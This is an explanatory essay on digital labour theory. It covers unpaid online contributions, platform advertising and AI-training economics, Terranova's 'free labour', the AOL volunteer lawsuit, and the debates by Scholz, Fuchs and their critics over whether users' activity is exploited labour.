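# Digital labour theory: free labour, playbour and the unpaid work behind platforms and AI

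## What the theory claims and the terms it needs

Digital labour theory is a body of work in media studies, sociology and political economy about people who do economically useful things online without pay, such as posting, rating, moderating, tagging photographs, modifying games and answering strangers' questions. Proponents, many of them Marxists, argue that much of this activity is work and that companies make money from it without sharing that money with the people who did it, though critics dispute nearly every part of this argument.

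For example, a bicycle mechanic might read a forum question about a creaking crank in 2014 and spend twenty minutes writing an answer. The mechanic likes helping and expects nothing in return. Other cyclists find the page through search engines for years afterwards, and the forum sells advertising beside it. In 2024 an AI company adds the page to the training text for a language model, a program that learns to write by predicting text, and charges a monthly fee for access to the model.

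In this case, the theory claims that the mechanic did productive work for which the forum and the AI company collected the money. That raises three questions. Was writing the answer labour, or a hobby that happened to be useful? Did it create economic value, or did that value come from the companies' own staff and machines? Did anyone exploit the mechanic, who was glad to write it? Answering yes to one question does not require answering yes to the others. A volunteer in a soup kitchen works, for example, but most people would not call the volunteer exploited. The companies' own vocabulary does not settle these questions either. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that platforms call the people who use them participants, contributors or guests, and avoid calling them staff. Those terms may hide work, but they may also fairly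 describe people who are chatting.

### Marx's vocabulary

Much of the debate uses terms from Karl Marx, the nineteenth-century critic of political economy, and several of them have narrower meanings than they do in everyday use.

Marx begins *Capital Volume One* with the commodity, a useful thing that people exchange. A thing has use value if it satisfies a want of any kind, and exchange value if it trades for other things in some proportion, such as a given amount of corn for a given amount of iron. Marx argued that such different things can be equal in exchange only if they share something, and that they share the human labour that went into them. The value of a commodity, in this sense, is the labour time that a producer of average skill needs to make it under normal conditions. When power looms roughly halved the labour needed to weave cloth, an hour of a hand-loom weaver's work produced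 only about half an hour's worth of value, although hand-loom weavers still took as long as before to make the same cloth.

Something can have use value without having value. Air, for example, is useful, but nobody made it. A person who grows vegetables for the family table uses labour to make something useful, but it is not a commodity. For Marx, even a product made for other people is a commodity only if it reaches them through exchange. The corn that the medieval peasant grew for the lord and the parson did not, so it was not a commodity. The mechanic's answer fits these categories awkwardly. It is useful to every cyclist who reads it and took twenty minutes of labour, but the mechanic gave it away. If there is a commodity here, it is something the forum sells later, such as advertising space or a licence to its archive, and the argument is over how much of the mechanic's labour went into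 it.

Value in Marx's sense also differs from price. Fuchs (2012), in *With or Without Marx?*, a defence of applying Marx to social media, measures value in hours of production and price in money. Most economists today explain prices by supply and demand, without Marx's concept of value, and use "value" to mean roughly what people would be willing to pay. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the forum and still disagree about whether the mechanic created value.

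To get from value to exploitation, Marx divides up the working day. A spinner works twelve hours and produces yarn worth 30 shillings. Of this, 24 shillings is the value of the cotton and of the wear on the spindle, which merely reappears in the yarn. The spinner's work adds the other 6 shillings, or sixpence an hour. The wage for the day is 3 shillings, enough to buy what the spinner needs to live. The spinner therefore makes up the wage in the first six hours, which Marx calls necessary labour, and during the remaining six hours produces another 3 shillings for the mill owner. Those later hours are surplus labour, and the 3 shillings are surplus value. The rate of surplus value compares the two parts of the day:

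surplus labour ÷ necessary labour = 6 hours ÷ 6 hours = 100%

The mill owner, who spent 27 shillings on materials and wages, would see a return of only about 11 per cent on the same day's business. Marx treats the higher figure as the exact measure of exploitation. Nobody has cheated the spinner, since Marx assumes that the employer pays the full value of the spinner's capacity to work. For Marx, exploitation is a technical term for the surplus hours, and it does not depend on harsh treatment or on how the spinner feels about the job. Liberal philosophers generally use the word to mean that one party takes unfair advantage of another.

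The mechanic has no wage, so the formula has no necessary hours to divide by. Fuchs therefore calls the rate of exploitation infinite, while the sociologist Adam Arvidsson, one of the critics Fuchs was replying to, concludes that labour without a price cannot be a source of value.

"Productive labour" causes similar confusion. Later in the first volume, Marx reserves the phrase for labour that produces surplus value for a capitalist. A schoolmaster is productive in this sense when the lessons enrich the school's owner, but a parent who gives the same lessons at home is not, however well the child learns. Calling a forum post unproductive is therefore not a criticism of it. In the manuscripts published as *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, Marx makes wage labour the first presupposition of productive labour, which on a literal reading excludes the mechanic. Theorists who want to include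 unpaid users can cite the schoolmaster chapter, where Marx allows that a person may labour productively as "an organ of the collective labourer", performing one small function in a larger process. But Marx immediately narrows the definition again, so the passage gives them only limited support.

Rent is income from controlling access to something rather than from producing it. Marx's model in *Capital Vol. III* is a farmer who pays a landowner every year for the right to invest in a piece of land. The landowner need not work, and may live in Constantinople while the estate is in Scotland. In Marx's theory, land has no value because no labour produced it, but it still has a price. If the usual rate of interest is 5 per cent, a plot that brings in £200 a year will sell for £4,000. Marx adds that when a tenant drains a field or puts up a building, the landowner keeps the improvement at the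 end of the lease and charges the next tenant more for it. Some critics of digital labour theory think that platforms are more like this landowner than like the mill owner. On that view, the forum earns its money by owning the place where people talk, and the mechanic resembles the tenant who improved the field.

### How an advertising platform earns money

A forum of this kind earns most of its income by selling its users' attention to advertisers. When a reader opens a page, the platform has one or more advertising spaces to fill and some information about the reader, such as the topics they follow and the links they have clicked. Advertisers have already set whom they want to reach and how much they will pay, and an automated auction picks the advertisement just before the page appears. Depending on the arrangement, the advertiser pays for each showing (an "impression"), each click, or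 each purchase that follows. Revenue is the number of impressions multiplied by the average price of one. A platform can therefore increase its revenue by keeping people on the site longer, showing them more advertisements, or learning enough about them to charge more for each advertisement.

Reddit, an American company whose users write its discussion boards and do most of the moderating, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Between July and September 2026 it took in $895 million, of which $847 million, or almost 95 per cent, came from advertising, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. Reddit attributed the growth in advertising to higher prices and more impressions. Its net income was $283 million. With about 130 million daily users, Reddit earned roughly $6.50 in advertising revenue per daily user for the quarter. The amount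 varies a good deal between users, since people who log in and use the app account for more than 80 per cent of what Reddit earns from its audience. The average reflects what advertisers paid for users' attention and does not directly measure what users' posts contributed.

On such a platform, the mechanic is both a writer and a reader. The mechanic's answer attracts readers to whom the forum can show advertisements, and the mechanic's own clicks help the forum target those advertisements. A platform pays for servers, engineers and sales staff, but it gets nearly all of its posts for free.

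More recently, forums have begun selling access to their archives of posts. Reddit (2026) reported $140 million of revenue from sources other than advertising in 2025, up from $15 million in 2023. It also listed $144 million that it had yet to earn under contracts longer than a year, mostly for licensing content. The AI developers Google and OpenAI signed agreements for access to Reddit's posts in 2024. Non-advertising revenue made up only about 6 per cent of Reddit's 2025 total, but the licensing deals matter to the theory because the company is selling access to what its users wrote.

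Such a licence is worth less if anyone can copy the text without one. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reported that Reddit planned to start testing a login-only version of its site in the last quarter of 2026 to protect user engagement, improve ad targeting and keep AI companies from scraping its content. Closing off the archive looks like the behaviour of Marx's landowner, but it is weak evidence for that comparison, because a company that had written all its content itself would have the same reason to restrict access.

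### How developers make a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound or code. To build a language model, the kind that would use the mechanic's answer, developers first collect data. They use programs called crawlers to copy billions of public web pages, and they also add books, computer code and material licensed from publishers and forums.

Most of the collected text is of poor quality, so developers filter it. Software strips out menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and spam, and scores the remaining text. Users can contribute their judgements to this filtering as well as their words. OpenAI built the training text for GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a net score of at least three votes. Users who only voted on posts therefore helped choose what the model was trained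 on.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, usually a word or part of a word. Suppose the mechanic wrote "tighten the crank bolt". Given the first three words, the model might assign "bolt" a probability of 5 per cent. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "bolt" slightly more likely in that position. It repeats the procedure over trillions of words. The mechanic's answer has a tiny effect on parameters that all the other texts also affect, and it is not stored as a file in the finished model, so it is hard to say what any one contribution did. Models do sometimes memorise passages, however, especially ones that recur often in the data.

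A pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions, so developers tune it on human feedback. People, often contract workers, write good answers for the model to imitate and mark the better of two answers it has produced. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer, then use its scores to adjust the first model further. They can also use ratings from ordinary users. Developers now supplement human judgements with feedback from other models and with mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

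The people behind a model are thus in different positions. The contract worker who compares answers is paid, though often badly. The mechanic has no contract with the AI company and may never learn that the answer was useful to it. Somewhere between them is the person who solves a reCAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell humans from bots. Casilli notes that the solutions have helped to improve Google's image recognition and the self-driving cars of its sister company Waymo. "Digital labour", the broad term for paid or unpaid work done through digital platforms, can cover all three. Nobody doubts that the contract worker has a job, so a complaint about the wages needs no special theory. The mechanic's case does need one, and it is harder than the cases the theory's founders wrote about, because the AI company may not have existed when the mechanic posted the answer.

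### Where the theory came from

The main ideas are older than social media. Casilli traces one source to 1970s feminist writing on unpaid housework. Another is Dallas Smythe, a Canadian political economist of communication, who in 1977 introduced the term "audience commodity" for the attention that media companies gather and sell to advertisers. In the 1990s, the philosopher Maurizio Lazzarato used the term "immaterial labour" for work that creates the informational or cultural content of goods, including the shaping of tastes and opinion.

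Tiziana Terranova's 2000 essay "Free Labor" uses its title term for unpaid, willingly given activity on which the digital economy depends. In 2005, Julian Kücklich added playbour, meaning play that produces something a company can profit from. Trebor Scholz's 2012 collection, *Digital Labor: The Internet as Playground and Factory*, brought together many participants in the debate under the broader term digital labour. Later work covers AI. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) describes the hidden workforce behind automated services, and Casilli's 2025 chapter extends the argument to people who train AI systems while using a platform.

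## Terranova's concept of free labour

In April 2000 Tiziana Terranova, then teaching cultural studies at the University of East London, posted a short version of her essay *Free labor* to nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture. She described users' labour as "un-waged, sometimes exploited, voluntary" and called it the most consistent trait of the internet economy (Terranova, 2000). The journal *Social Text* published the full essay that summer, and *electronic book review* later reprinted it (Terranova, 2003).

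Terranova's examples come from the web of the dot-com boom, before Facebook or YouTube existed. People built amateur websites, modified software, wrote to mailing lists and built spaces in the shared text-based worlds known as MUDs and MOOs, mostly without pay. She set out to explain how this activity related to the businesses growing up around it.

### The argument

Terranova separates labour from employment because people can work without having a job, as Marx recognised and feminists later stressed. She adds that many people whom governments count as unemployed do badly paid informal work, some of it for new media companies. Job statistics would therefore miss many of the people who kept the web going. A study of "knowledge workers", a category much discussed at the time, would also miss many of them, because people disagreed about who belonged to it.

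She then argues that the internet needs a great deal of labour because a website is never finished. Visitors lose interest unless someone keeps changing it, so its owner sells something closer to a continuing process than a finished product. Paid designers and programmers do part of this work, and users do another part when they write messages and join conversations. Even users' visits help, because they bring in advertising. Not every contribution needs updating, and the bicycle mechanic's forum answer stayed useful for years without revision. But the forum would soon lose its readers if nobody posted new answers or removed spam.

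Terranova does not estimate how much of this labour is free. She writes only that "we can guess" it is a substantial amount, so her claim that the digital economy depends on free labour rests on examples.

Free labour is both unpaid and voluntary. In Terranova's account, volunteers and amateur web designers act on a desire to create things and communicate with others, and this desire is real even though society has shaped it.

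She also rejects a familiar left-wing account in which people create an authentic culture and companies then take it over. Commerce, she points out, was part of youth subcultures from the beginning. They grew up on earlier music and fashion that companies had sold them, and their members started independent record labels and small design shops to sell what they made. Similarly, people brought to the web the tastes and knowledge they had acquired over years of consuming media. Late capitalism, Terranova writes, "does not appropriate anything". It nurtures people's creativity, makes money from it and often wears them out, as in the burnout common at internet start-ups.

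This claim is a useful corrective to nostalgia, but it is hard to test. If all culture now begins inside capitalism, so does a hobby site that never earns anyone money, and it is difficult to think of a counterexample.

Terranova states that free labour is "not necessarily exploited labor", though later discussions often treat the two as the same. Her example is the early virtual communities, whose members built them for the pleasure of company and conversation and got quick answers to their questions in return. She is not entirely consistent, since near the start of the essay she calls free labour "enjoyed and exploited" at the same time. The phrase she used on nettime, "sometimes exploited", fits her argument best. She gives no test for deciding when free labour is exploited, and she does not attempt the moral argument needed to settle whether people can be wronged by work they enjoy.

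Terranova also places writing, reading and taking part in online discussion outside what Marx called abstract labour. She defines abstract labour as time given to producing value, whatever the product is useful for. It is the common measure that lets Marx compare corn with iron. Someone who writes to a mailing list cares about the subject and the other members, and is not selling hours. If Terranova is right, nobody can calculate a rate of surplus value for the mailing list as Marx did for the spinner.

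Yet Terranova also calls the internet "a continuous production of value". She must be using "value" more loosely here, and mostly seems to mean the money that companies make from knowledge, culture and feeling. Fuchs, who built on Terranova's work according to *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies*, argues the opposite, that using digital media is labour that produces value in Marx's sense.

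### The Italian sources

Much of this comes from the autonomists, a current of Italian Marxists that grew out of the factory conflicts of the 1960s and 1970s. Their idea of the "social factory" is that production has spread from the factory into the rest of society. Mario Tronti argued in 1962 that, as capitalism developed, all of society came to serve the factory. A car maker, for instance, depends on people it doesn't employ, such as the parents who feed its future workers, the teachers who teach them to read, and the friends from whom buyers learn to want a car. Terranova treats the internet as a particularly visible case of the social factory.

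Terranova takes the idea of immaterial labour from Maurizio Lazzarato. *Immaterial Labor* (Lazzarato, 2013), an essay first published in English in 1996, explains that producing a commodity's informational content increasingly means using computers and communicating with colleagues. Producing its cultural content includes activities people do not usually recognise as work, such as setting fashions.

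Lazzarato thought managers had changed what they wanted from workers as a result. A foreman on an assembly line could prescribe each movement, but a company that needs its staff to communicate and solve problems must also draw on their personalities. Managers tell them to express themselves and take responsibility, but keep power over what the company does. Lazzarato also described very small businesses outside large companies, often just one person, that form for a single project and dissolve when it ends. For people who work this way, leisure and working time become hard to tell apart.

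Most of Lazzarato's examples of immaterial labour come from industries in which people expect payment, such as advertising, fashion, photography and software. Terranova extends the concept to people who do not expect payment. She relies on a passage in which Lazzarato says that the capacity for immaterial labour is not confined to skilled workers. Young people and the unemployed have it too, as a "virtuality", an ability that is real but has not yet taken a definite form. On this view, a teenager who runs a fan site uses the same general abilities as an advertising copywriter. This helps explain why amateurs could supply so much of the web, but it does not show that the teenager and the copywriter are in the same economic position.

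The third idea, the general intellect, comes from a passage in Marx's *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in the late 1850s. Marx predicted that scientific and social knowledge would become the main force of production and that workers would move to the edge of the process, tending the machines. Wealth would then depend less on hours worked, and an economy that still measured it in hours would break down. Virno (2001), in *General intellect*, argues that knowledge did become central to production, but the breakdown did not follow and people went on working for bosses.

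Paolo Virno mainly criticises Marx for locating the general intellect entirely in machinery. Virno argues that it also exists in people's ordinary abilities, such as speaking, remembering and learning. He calls the people who have these abilities "mass intellectuality", and gives "the speaker, not the scientist" as a good example. Terranova quotes an earlier essay in which Virno wrote that "an important part of knowledge cannot be deposited in machines" and exists only when people work together. The owner of a message board, for example, can buy servers and software, but the board is worthless until people talk to each other on it. Language models make Virno's claim less certain, because their developers train them on records of such conversations.

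Virno's account also clarifies Terranova's remark about abstract labour. If production draws on abilities that people develop and use throughout their lives, their working hours are a poor measure of what they contribute. Neither writer offers another measure.

### The gift economy and open source

Terranova wrote partly in reply to Richard Barbrook, a British critic of Silicon Valley's free-market enthusiasts. Barbrook had a more hopeful explanation of why people gave so much away online. He took the idea of a gift economy from the Situationists, radicals of the 1950s and 1960s who admired tribal societies in which, as they understood it, exchanging gifts held people together without a state or a market. In *The Hi-Tech Gift Economy*, Barbrook (1998) argues that internet users did something similar when they circulated free information by e-mail, in newsgroups or on websites. His best examples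 were Linux, an operating system, and Apache, a program that delivers web pages, both of which programmers had developed largely by sharing their code. The following year, as Salon (1999) reported, he suggested in another essay, "Cybercommunism", that giving information away could be "more efficient than commodity exchange" as well as more enjoyable.

Barbrook thought the gift economy was tied to business, writing that gifts and money "co-exist in symbiosis", a line Terranova quotes. But he also saw in it the beginnings of a kind of communism that might eventually outgrow capitalism, though companies were trying to contain it. Terranova thought he exaggerated its independence. In her view, the gifts were already part of how the digital economy made money and maintained its supply of capable workers.

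Barbrook and Terranova disagreed about Netscape, which released the code of its web browser in 1998 and invited outside programmers to fix and improve it. Barbrook welcomed the decision as a sign of the gift economy's strength. John Horvarth noted that Netscape had just had a poor quarter and was hinting at job cuts, and he suspected that it wanted hobbyists to do the work of its staff. Later that year Netscape bought NewHoo, a web directory compiled by volunteers. Webster (1999), in *On the Net, there is such a thing as free labor*, reported that Lycos and Deja.com were also using volunteers instead of salaried staff to build directories. Terranova took the Netscape case as evidence that digital companies had come to rely on unpaid work, whatever the programmers thought they were doing.

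Barbrook's theory better explains why a programmer would contribute. Copying software costs almost nothing, so someone who gives away one fix can get back a whole program that thousands of people have improved. But Terranova's theory can explain why venture capitalists were attending open source conferences, which Barbrook's largely cannot. Companies such as Cygnus left the code free and charged for technical support, packaging and upgrades, so every improvement by volunteers gave them a better product to support.

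Open source is an awkward case for the concept of free labour. Employers paid some of the programmers to contribute, so their work was not free in Terranova's first sense. Unpaid contributors kept something valuable, because an open source licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the program. If Netscape had closed, they could have carried on developing the browser without it. A volunteer who spent years building up a chat room on a company's private network could not take the room elsewhere. The term "free labour" covers both the unpaid programmer and the chat room volunteer, without distinguishing between what they end up with.

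Terranova noticed that open source had attracted far more attention than the work of keeping mailing lists and chat rooms going. She put this down to a masculine idea of labour, in which writing an operating system looked like work but "just chatting for free" did not. She does not compare press coverage or count the men and women in either group, and journalists might have preferred Linux because it was a rival to Microsoft and investors were interested in it. Her suggestion is still plausible, because people have often failed to count the sociable and caring activity they expect of women as work. America Online, the company she had in mind, took chatting seriously enough to train people to do it.

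### The America Online volunteers

America Online (AOL) dominated American internet access in the 1990s. It connected subscribers to the web and offered them chat rooms and message boards that only they could use. Volunteers hosted the chats, enforced the rules and helped schoolchildren with their homework. Some also built pages with RAINMAN, AOL's publishing tool. AOL called the volunteers "remote staff" and later "community leaders".

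Terranova, citing *Wired* magazine, writes that over 30,000 community leaders helped AOL generate at least $7 million a month in 1996. That is about $233 a month per volunteer, but the revenue also depended on AOL's network and paid employees, so the figure doesn't measure what the volunteers produced. The number of volunteers is also uncertain. Terranova puts it at 15,000 in 1999, and reports of the later lawsuit mention 10,000.

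The best account of the AOL volunteers' work is *America Online volunteers* (Postigo, 2009), which draws on files that Postigo obtained from the US Department of Labor under freedom of information law. A would-be chat host took four online classes of one to three hours each, sat an exam and then worked beside an experienced host for at least two months. Hosts had to cover at least two two-hour shifts a week, and volunteers submitted time cards and work logs. AOL's 67-page manual told hosts to show good humour in difficult situations and suggested conversation starters, such as asking whether anyone could recommend a film. One volunteer told investigators that, before 1996, volunteers had created or managed 90 per cent of what subscribers saw and used. That figure needs some caution, because by then the volunteers were arguing that AOL should have paid them. But the training and time cards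 are enough to show that AOL regarded the volunteers' friendliness as part of its product.

The volunteers were also compensated. Until 1996 AOL charged for access by the hour, and volunteers earned two hours of online credit for every hour they worked. Postigo's earlier article, *Emerging Sources of Labor on the Internet* (2003), gives the price as $3 to $6 an hour, which would make the credit worth $6 to $12. In practice, one of the two hours covered the time the volunteer had just spent online. AOL then introduced unlimited access for $19.95 a month, and the reward became a free account. For someone working four hours a week, this came to about $1.15 an hour. Volunteers were no poorer than before, since access had become cheap for everybody, but they had lost most of their financial reason to volunteer.

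In the same period a former volunteer, Erol Trobee, sued AOL for about $600 in unused credits and produced a manual that described the volunteers' duties as those of employees. AOL settled. One of its lawyers then wrote an internal memo conceding that the relationship had some features of employment, and advised the company to treat the volunteers as contractors, outsource their work or hire them. AOL put them under a separate organisation, stopped calling them staff and withdrew their access to RAINMAN, so they lost much of their control over the work. In autumn 1996 some went on strike over a plan to charge them $5 a month for their accounts, according to InternetNews' *AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages*.

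In early 1999, seven AOL volunteers asked the Labor Department to investigate whether the company owed them back wages. The Washington Examiner's *LABOR OF LOVE* argued that officials should laugh at the complaint and attend to real sweatshops. The department investigated and closed the case in September 2001. Meanwhile, two former volunteers, Brian Williams and Kelly Hallissey, had brought a class action in a federal court in Manhattan. Their lawyer, Leon Greenberg, argued that minimum wage law did not allow a for-profit business to accept this kind of work as a gift, and estimated that AOL might owe as much as $20 million.

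The volunteers' willingness did not defeat their claim. CJR's *AOL Settled with Unpaid “Volunteers” for $15 Million* (2011) explains that American courts look at how a working relationship operates, including how much control the company has and who profits, regardless of what the two sides call it. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1985, members of a religious foundation had worked in its commercial businesses and objected to being paid. The foundation had to pay them anyway, partly because unpaid staff gave it an unfair advantage over its competitors.

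About 2,000 volunteers joined the suit against AOL, which the court refused to dismiss. AOL ended the volunteer programme in June 2005 and moved to settle in 2009, reportedly for $15 million, though Greenberg would not discuss the terms with CJR. Split equally, that would be about $7,500 each before legal fees. The settlement received final approval in May 2010, according to Coyote Communications, a website about volunteering. Because the case ended without a trial, no court decided whether the community leaders had been employees.

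Terranova, writing before most of this had happened, remarked that only a handful of volunteers had turned against AOL while the rest stayed on. That looks too optimistic given how many people joined the lawsuit, although some may have joined simply because there was money to claim. Postigo's evidence supports her on the more important point that the volunteers' enthusiasm was real. Many had enjoyed the companionship and feeling useful, and some hoped for a job. Postigo concludes that the arrangement failed less over money than over the volunteers' loss of control and of rewards they thought reasonable. They began to describe themselves as employees after AOL had changed the conditions of their volunteering.

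### Management and the labour process

This history gives some support to the most direct criticism of Terranova's reading of the case. In *From Terranova to Terra Firma*, Diane van den Broek (2010), who studies work and organisations, argues that Terranova focuses so much on volunteers' desires that she overlooks the people managing them. Van den Broek starts from the labour process, meaning the way an employer organises and supervises work. An employer who hires someone for a day has bought the person's time, but still has to get a day's effort out of it. Managers and workers continually negotiate how much effort a wage will buy, and van den Broek thinks this is as true of digital work as of any other kind. She cites a British survey in which fewer than 60 per cent of knowledge workers reported even some flexibility in their schedules.

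Van den Broek points out that many AOL volunteers did jobs similar to those of paid staff in return for cheaper accounts and, allegedly, promises of future employment. They went to court after AOL took the perks away. To her, this looks like an ordinary dispute between labour and capital, which can be explained without a theory of a new economy. Unpaid work, such as housework, is not new either.

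Van den Broek is right that Terranova neglects management. Terranova's essay opens with AOL and returns to it several times, but it does not discuss the shifts, time cards or training, which all bear on whether the volunteers were in effect employees. Postigo's files, if anything, strengthen this objection, but they also complicate van den Broek's explanation of the lawsuit. She dates the $5 charge to around 1999, whereas InternetNews dates its announcement, and the strike against it, to 1996. If the earlier date is correct, nearly three years passed before the volunteers sued, and AOL's tighter control and its dismissal of critics probably mattered as much as the lost perks.

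Other parts of the criticism miss Terranova's argument. She describes the digital economy as a new phase in a longer history, and does not say that employment is disappearing or that free labour is new. She also says that capital wants to keep control of what people produce online. Van den Broek overcorrects when she writes that digital labour, "like all other labour, is shaped by an employment contract". The bicycle mechanic has no contract, wage or supervisor, so there is no bargain over effort for researchers to study.

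The bloggers who wrote for the *Huffington Post*, a news site that AOL bought in 2011 for $315 million, were in much the same position. They chose their own subjects, had no deadlines and could stop whenever they liked, which, as CJR observed at the time of the sale, would have made it hard for them to claim wages as AOL's chat hosts had. Some of them sued instead for $105 million of the proceeds, but a federal judge ruled against them, as Courthouse News reported in *Huffington Post Bloggers Cannot Cash In on Profits*. Van den Broek's approach helps to explain why the chat hosts had the stronger claim to be employees, but it is less useful for explaining what the bloggers contributed to the company, which is the kind of contribution Terranova's concept was meant to draw attention to.

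## How digital labour became the wider term

Terranova wrote mainly about people who set out to make or run something, such as a website or chat room. By the late 2000s, hundreds of millions of people were using social networks, and most viewed far more content than they made. Trebor Scholz, a media scholar at the New School in New York, extended the argument about unpaid contributors to these ordinary users.

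### From volunteers to ordinary users

In April 2007 Scholz published a short essay called "What the MySpace Generation Should Know About Working for Free", and universities began inviting him to speak. In *Introduction Trebor Scholz (The Internet as Playground and Factory)*, a mailing-list message, Scholz (2009) recalled that students "shut down" when he told them that internet users were exploited. If he asked whether they felt used online, they often said yes, but leaving a site like Facebook seemed almost impossible because of the social consequences. They were also more willing to discuss "expropriation", meaning companies taking what users had produced. These conversations are weak evidence of what students believed, because asking people whether they feel used encourages them to say yes, but they do suggest that some of the resistance was to the word "exploitation".

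Scholz hoped a large conference would make the subject respectable. "The Internet as Playground and Factory" took place at the New School in November 2009, with more than 100 speakers and about 1,200 registered participants. In his introduction of the same title, hosted on platform.coop, Scholz wrote that only a small fraction of the world's internet users posted videos, photographs or short messages. The rest gave their attention, leaving traces of their interests and friendships that companies collected and sold.

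Terranova had already counted visits to a website as a contribution, but Scholz gave people who only visit a much larger place in the theory. Terranova's free labour is willingly given. AOL's chat hosts fit that description because they knew hosting was a service to AOL and agreed to provide it. Someone looking at a friend's holiday photographs has chosen to look at them, but may supply data without ever having thought about it, and "free labour" describes that case badly.

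Scholz was less sure what followed from this. He thought Marx's account of exploitation was of limited use for social media, and that paying people for each image they tagged might insult them. He also admitted that few definitions of labour adequately covered what people did online. The speakers disagreed too, and Fuchs (2009), in *Conference Report*, sorted their views into three overlapping positions. Some saw a fair exchange, in which companies made money and users got free services. Others thought companies had too much power but expected projects such as free software to improve matters. A third group, whose vocabulary of class and exploitation Fuchs shares, held that companies profited at users' expense and that only wider political change would stop them.

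### What the collection argued

The collection that grew out of the conference has fourteen chapters. Scholz's introduction starts from the claim that companies profit from activities that do not "feel, look, or smell like labor at all". In *Digital labor*, a review of the book, Brown (2014) quotes Scholz as writing of "new forms of labor but old forms of exploitation". This is much more confident than his statement for the conference.

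The opening chapter, *In Search of the Lost Paycheck* by Andrew Ross, gives the clearest version of the claim about ordinary users. Ross explains that when Facebook's users click on links, keep up with friends or polish their profiles, they supply the data that its paying customers want. By Ross's figures, Facebook took in about $4.3 billion in 2011 with little more than 2,000 employees, or roughly $2 million per employee. Ross considers this ratio historically unusual and connects it to the value of what users provide. The ratio at most suggests that connection, because software costs little to copy, and a company whose own staff had written a popular program could also earn a great deal per employee.

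Ross thinks companies were already looking for cheap or free work, and that digital technology made it easier to find but did not create the demand. Examples from outside the internet support this view. Newspapers were printing readers' letters long before websites had comment sections. During the American screenwriters' strike of 1988, the Fox network approved *COPS*, a programme that followed real police officers and needed no paid actors. Unpaid internships spread in offices at about the same time as user-generated content spread online.

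The contributors disagreed about how literally to take the word "labour". In a new conclusion to her essay, Terranova described calling users' participation labour as "a political choice" more than an indisputable fact. Sevignani (2013), in *Review of the Book "Digital Labor"*, reports that she used it to argue that wages were no longer an adequate way to distribute wealth that people produced together. Fuchs, by contrast, treated the exploitation of users as a fact about how platforms make profits. Mark Andrejevic, who studies surveillance and media, also thought companies could exploit users. But he warned against using the same term for brutal workplaces and online shopping, and said nobody had yet properly defined exploitation for people without wages.

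They also wanted different remedies. Abigail De Kosnik proposed that fans who publicise and rework films and television programmes should get a share of advertising revenue or a route into paid jobs. Sevignani objected that this would fit fans into capitalism when the aim should be to replace it. Fuchs wanted an internet held in common, which he thought required a communist society. De Kosnik's proposal takes more account of what fans might accept, although she conceded that they were unlikely to form a union because many regard fandom as the opposite of business.

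Brown mainly complains that several contributors said little about why people enjoy these activities. McKenzie Wark, for example, described players of the online game *World of Warcraft* as paying for the privilege of labouring, but did not consider why they love the game. This is a serious omission in a book about activities that people mostly choose.

Sevignani's more basic objection was that the contributors shared no definition of digital labour. He asked what a digital wage worker would be if digital labour meant the same as free labour. This difficulty already arose in the book, which also covered paid work. Ayhan Aytes wrote about Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks such as labelling images. Lisa Nakamura wrote about people who play *World of Warcraft* for a living, gathering virtual goods that resellers sell to other players for real money. One person could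 therefore be playing the game for leisure while another did the same things in it as paid work.

### Scholz's turn to paid work

For a time Scholz extended the idea further beyond employment. In *From Mobile Playgrounds to Sweatshop City*, a pamphlet he wrote with Laura Liu, he suggested that people's location and movements became economic assets "without being recognized as labor". One of his examples was a 2007 advertising campaign in which electronic billboards detected the key fobs of Mini drivers who had signed up, and greeted them by name. BMW, which makes the Mini, could learn about their daily routines. If driving past a billboard on the way to the office counts as labour, it is difficult to set a limit on the term.

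By 2015 Scholz had turned his attention to people who needed the money. In a lecture that Public Seminar published as *think outside the boss* (2015), he focused on Mechanical Turk, Uber and Amazon's warehouses. New workers on Mechanical Turk earned two or three dollars an hour. Clients could reject a finished task without giving a reason and still keep it. One worker with an accounting degree reported working 60 hours or more a week to make $150 to $200, or at most about $3.30 an hour.

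Scholz now said that a definition of digital labour had to include both paid and unpaid forms, as well as the miners and factory workers who make the hardware. In 2009 he had written of a "total labor society", but he now told his audience that "Non-labor is still alive and well", since billions of people had no internet connection. He defended the word "labour" because it connected platform workers to earlier struggles over the eight-hour day, sick leave and pensions, and he ended by proposing platforms that their workers would own. His defence is more convincing for someone who labels images for 60 hours a week than for someone looking at holiday photographs, who has little need for a limit on working hours. Bad pay on Mechanical Turk is also not evidence that unpaid posting is labour.

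### Definition and limits

The broad definition of digital labour, as paid or unpaid work through digital platforms, is workable if "through" means that the platform organises the activity or collects its output. The definition then covers the bicycle mechanic's forum answer, image labelling on Mechanical Turk and an Uber journey, even though driving is a physical job. It excludes an accountant using a spreadsheet, the miners and factory workers whom Scholz wanted to include, and an Amazon warehouse worker, whose employer owns a platform but who has an ordinary job in a building.

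Other writers draw the boundary differently. In *Digital Labor* (2022), Kylie Jarrett counts a courier, well-paid programmers and herself as digital labourers. The book begins with the courier, Thiago Cortes, who earned an average of €10.50 an hour working for Deliveroo in Dublin and died in 2020 after a hit-and-run driver struck him. The programmers worked for Google and Facebook, across the river from where he was hit. Jarrett read about his death on social media the next morning and, as she scrolled, produced data for similar companies.

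Jarrett considered several ways to justify grouping them together. Using digital tools was too broad a test because nearly every worker now uses them. Making a digital product would include the miner who digs up metal for phones but exclude the courier. She settled on three groups within the digital media industries: users, people who find work through platforms, and more or less permanent employees. She acknowledged that these boundaries were "relatively arbitrary".

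### Work and labour

Fuchs and Sevignani (2013), in *What is Digital Labour?*, tried to supply the missing foundations by distinguishing work from labour. Marx wrote in German, which commonly uses *Arbeit* for both. His collaborator Friedrich Engels pointed out that English has two words and suggested "work" for activity that makes something useful and "labour" for activity that creates value in Marx's sense.

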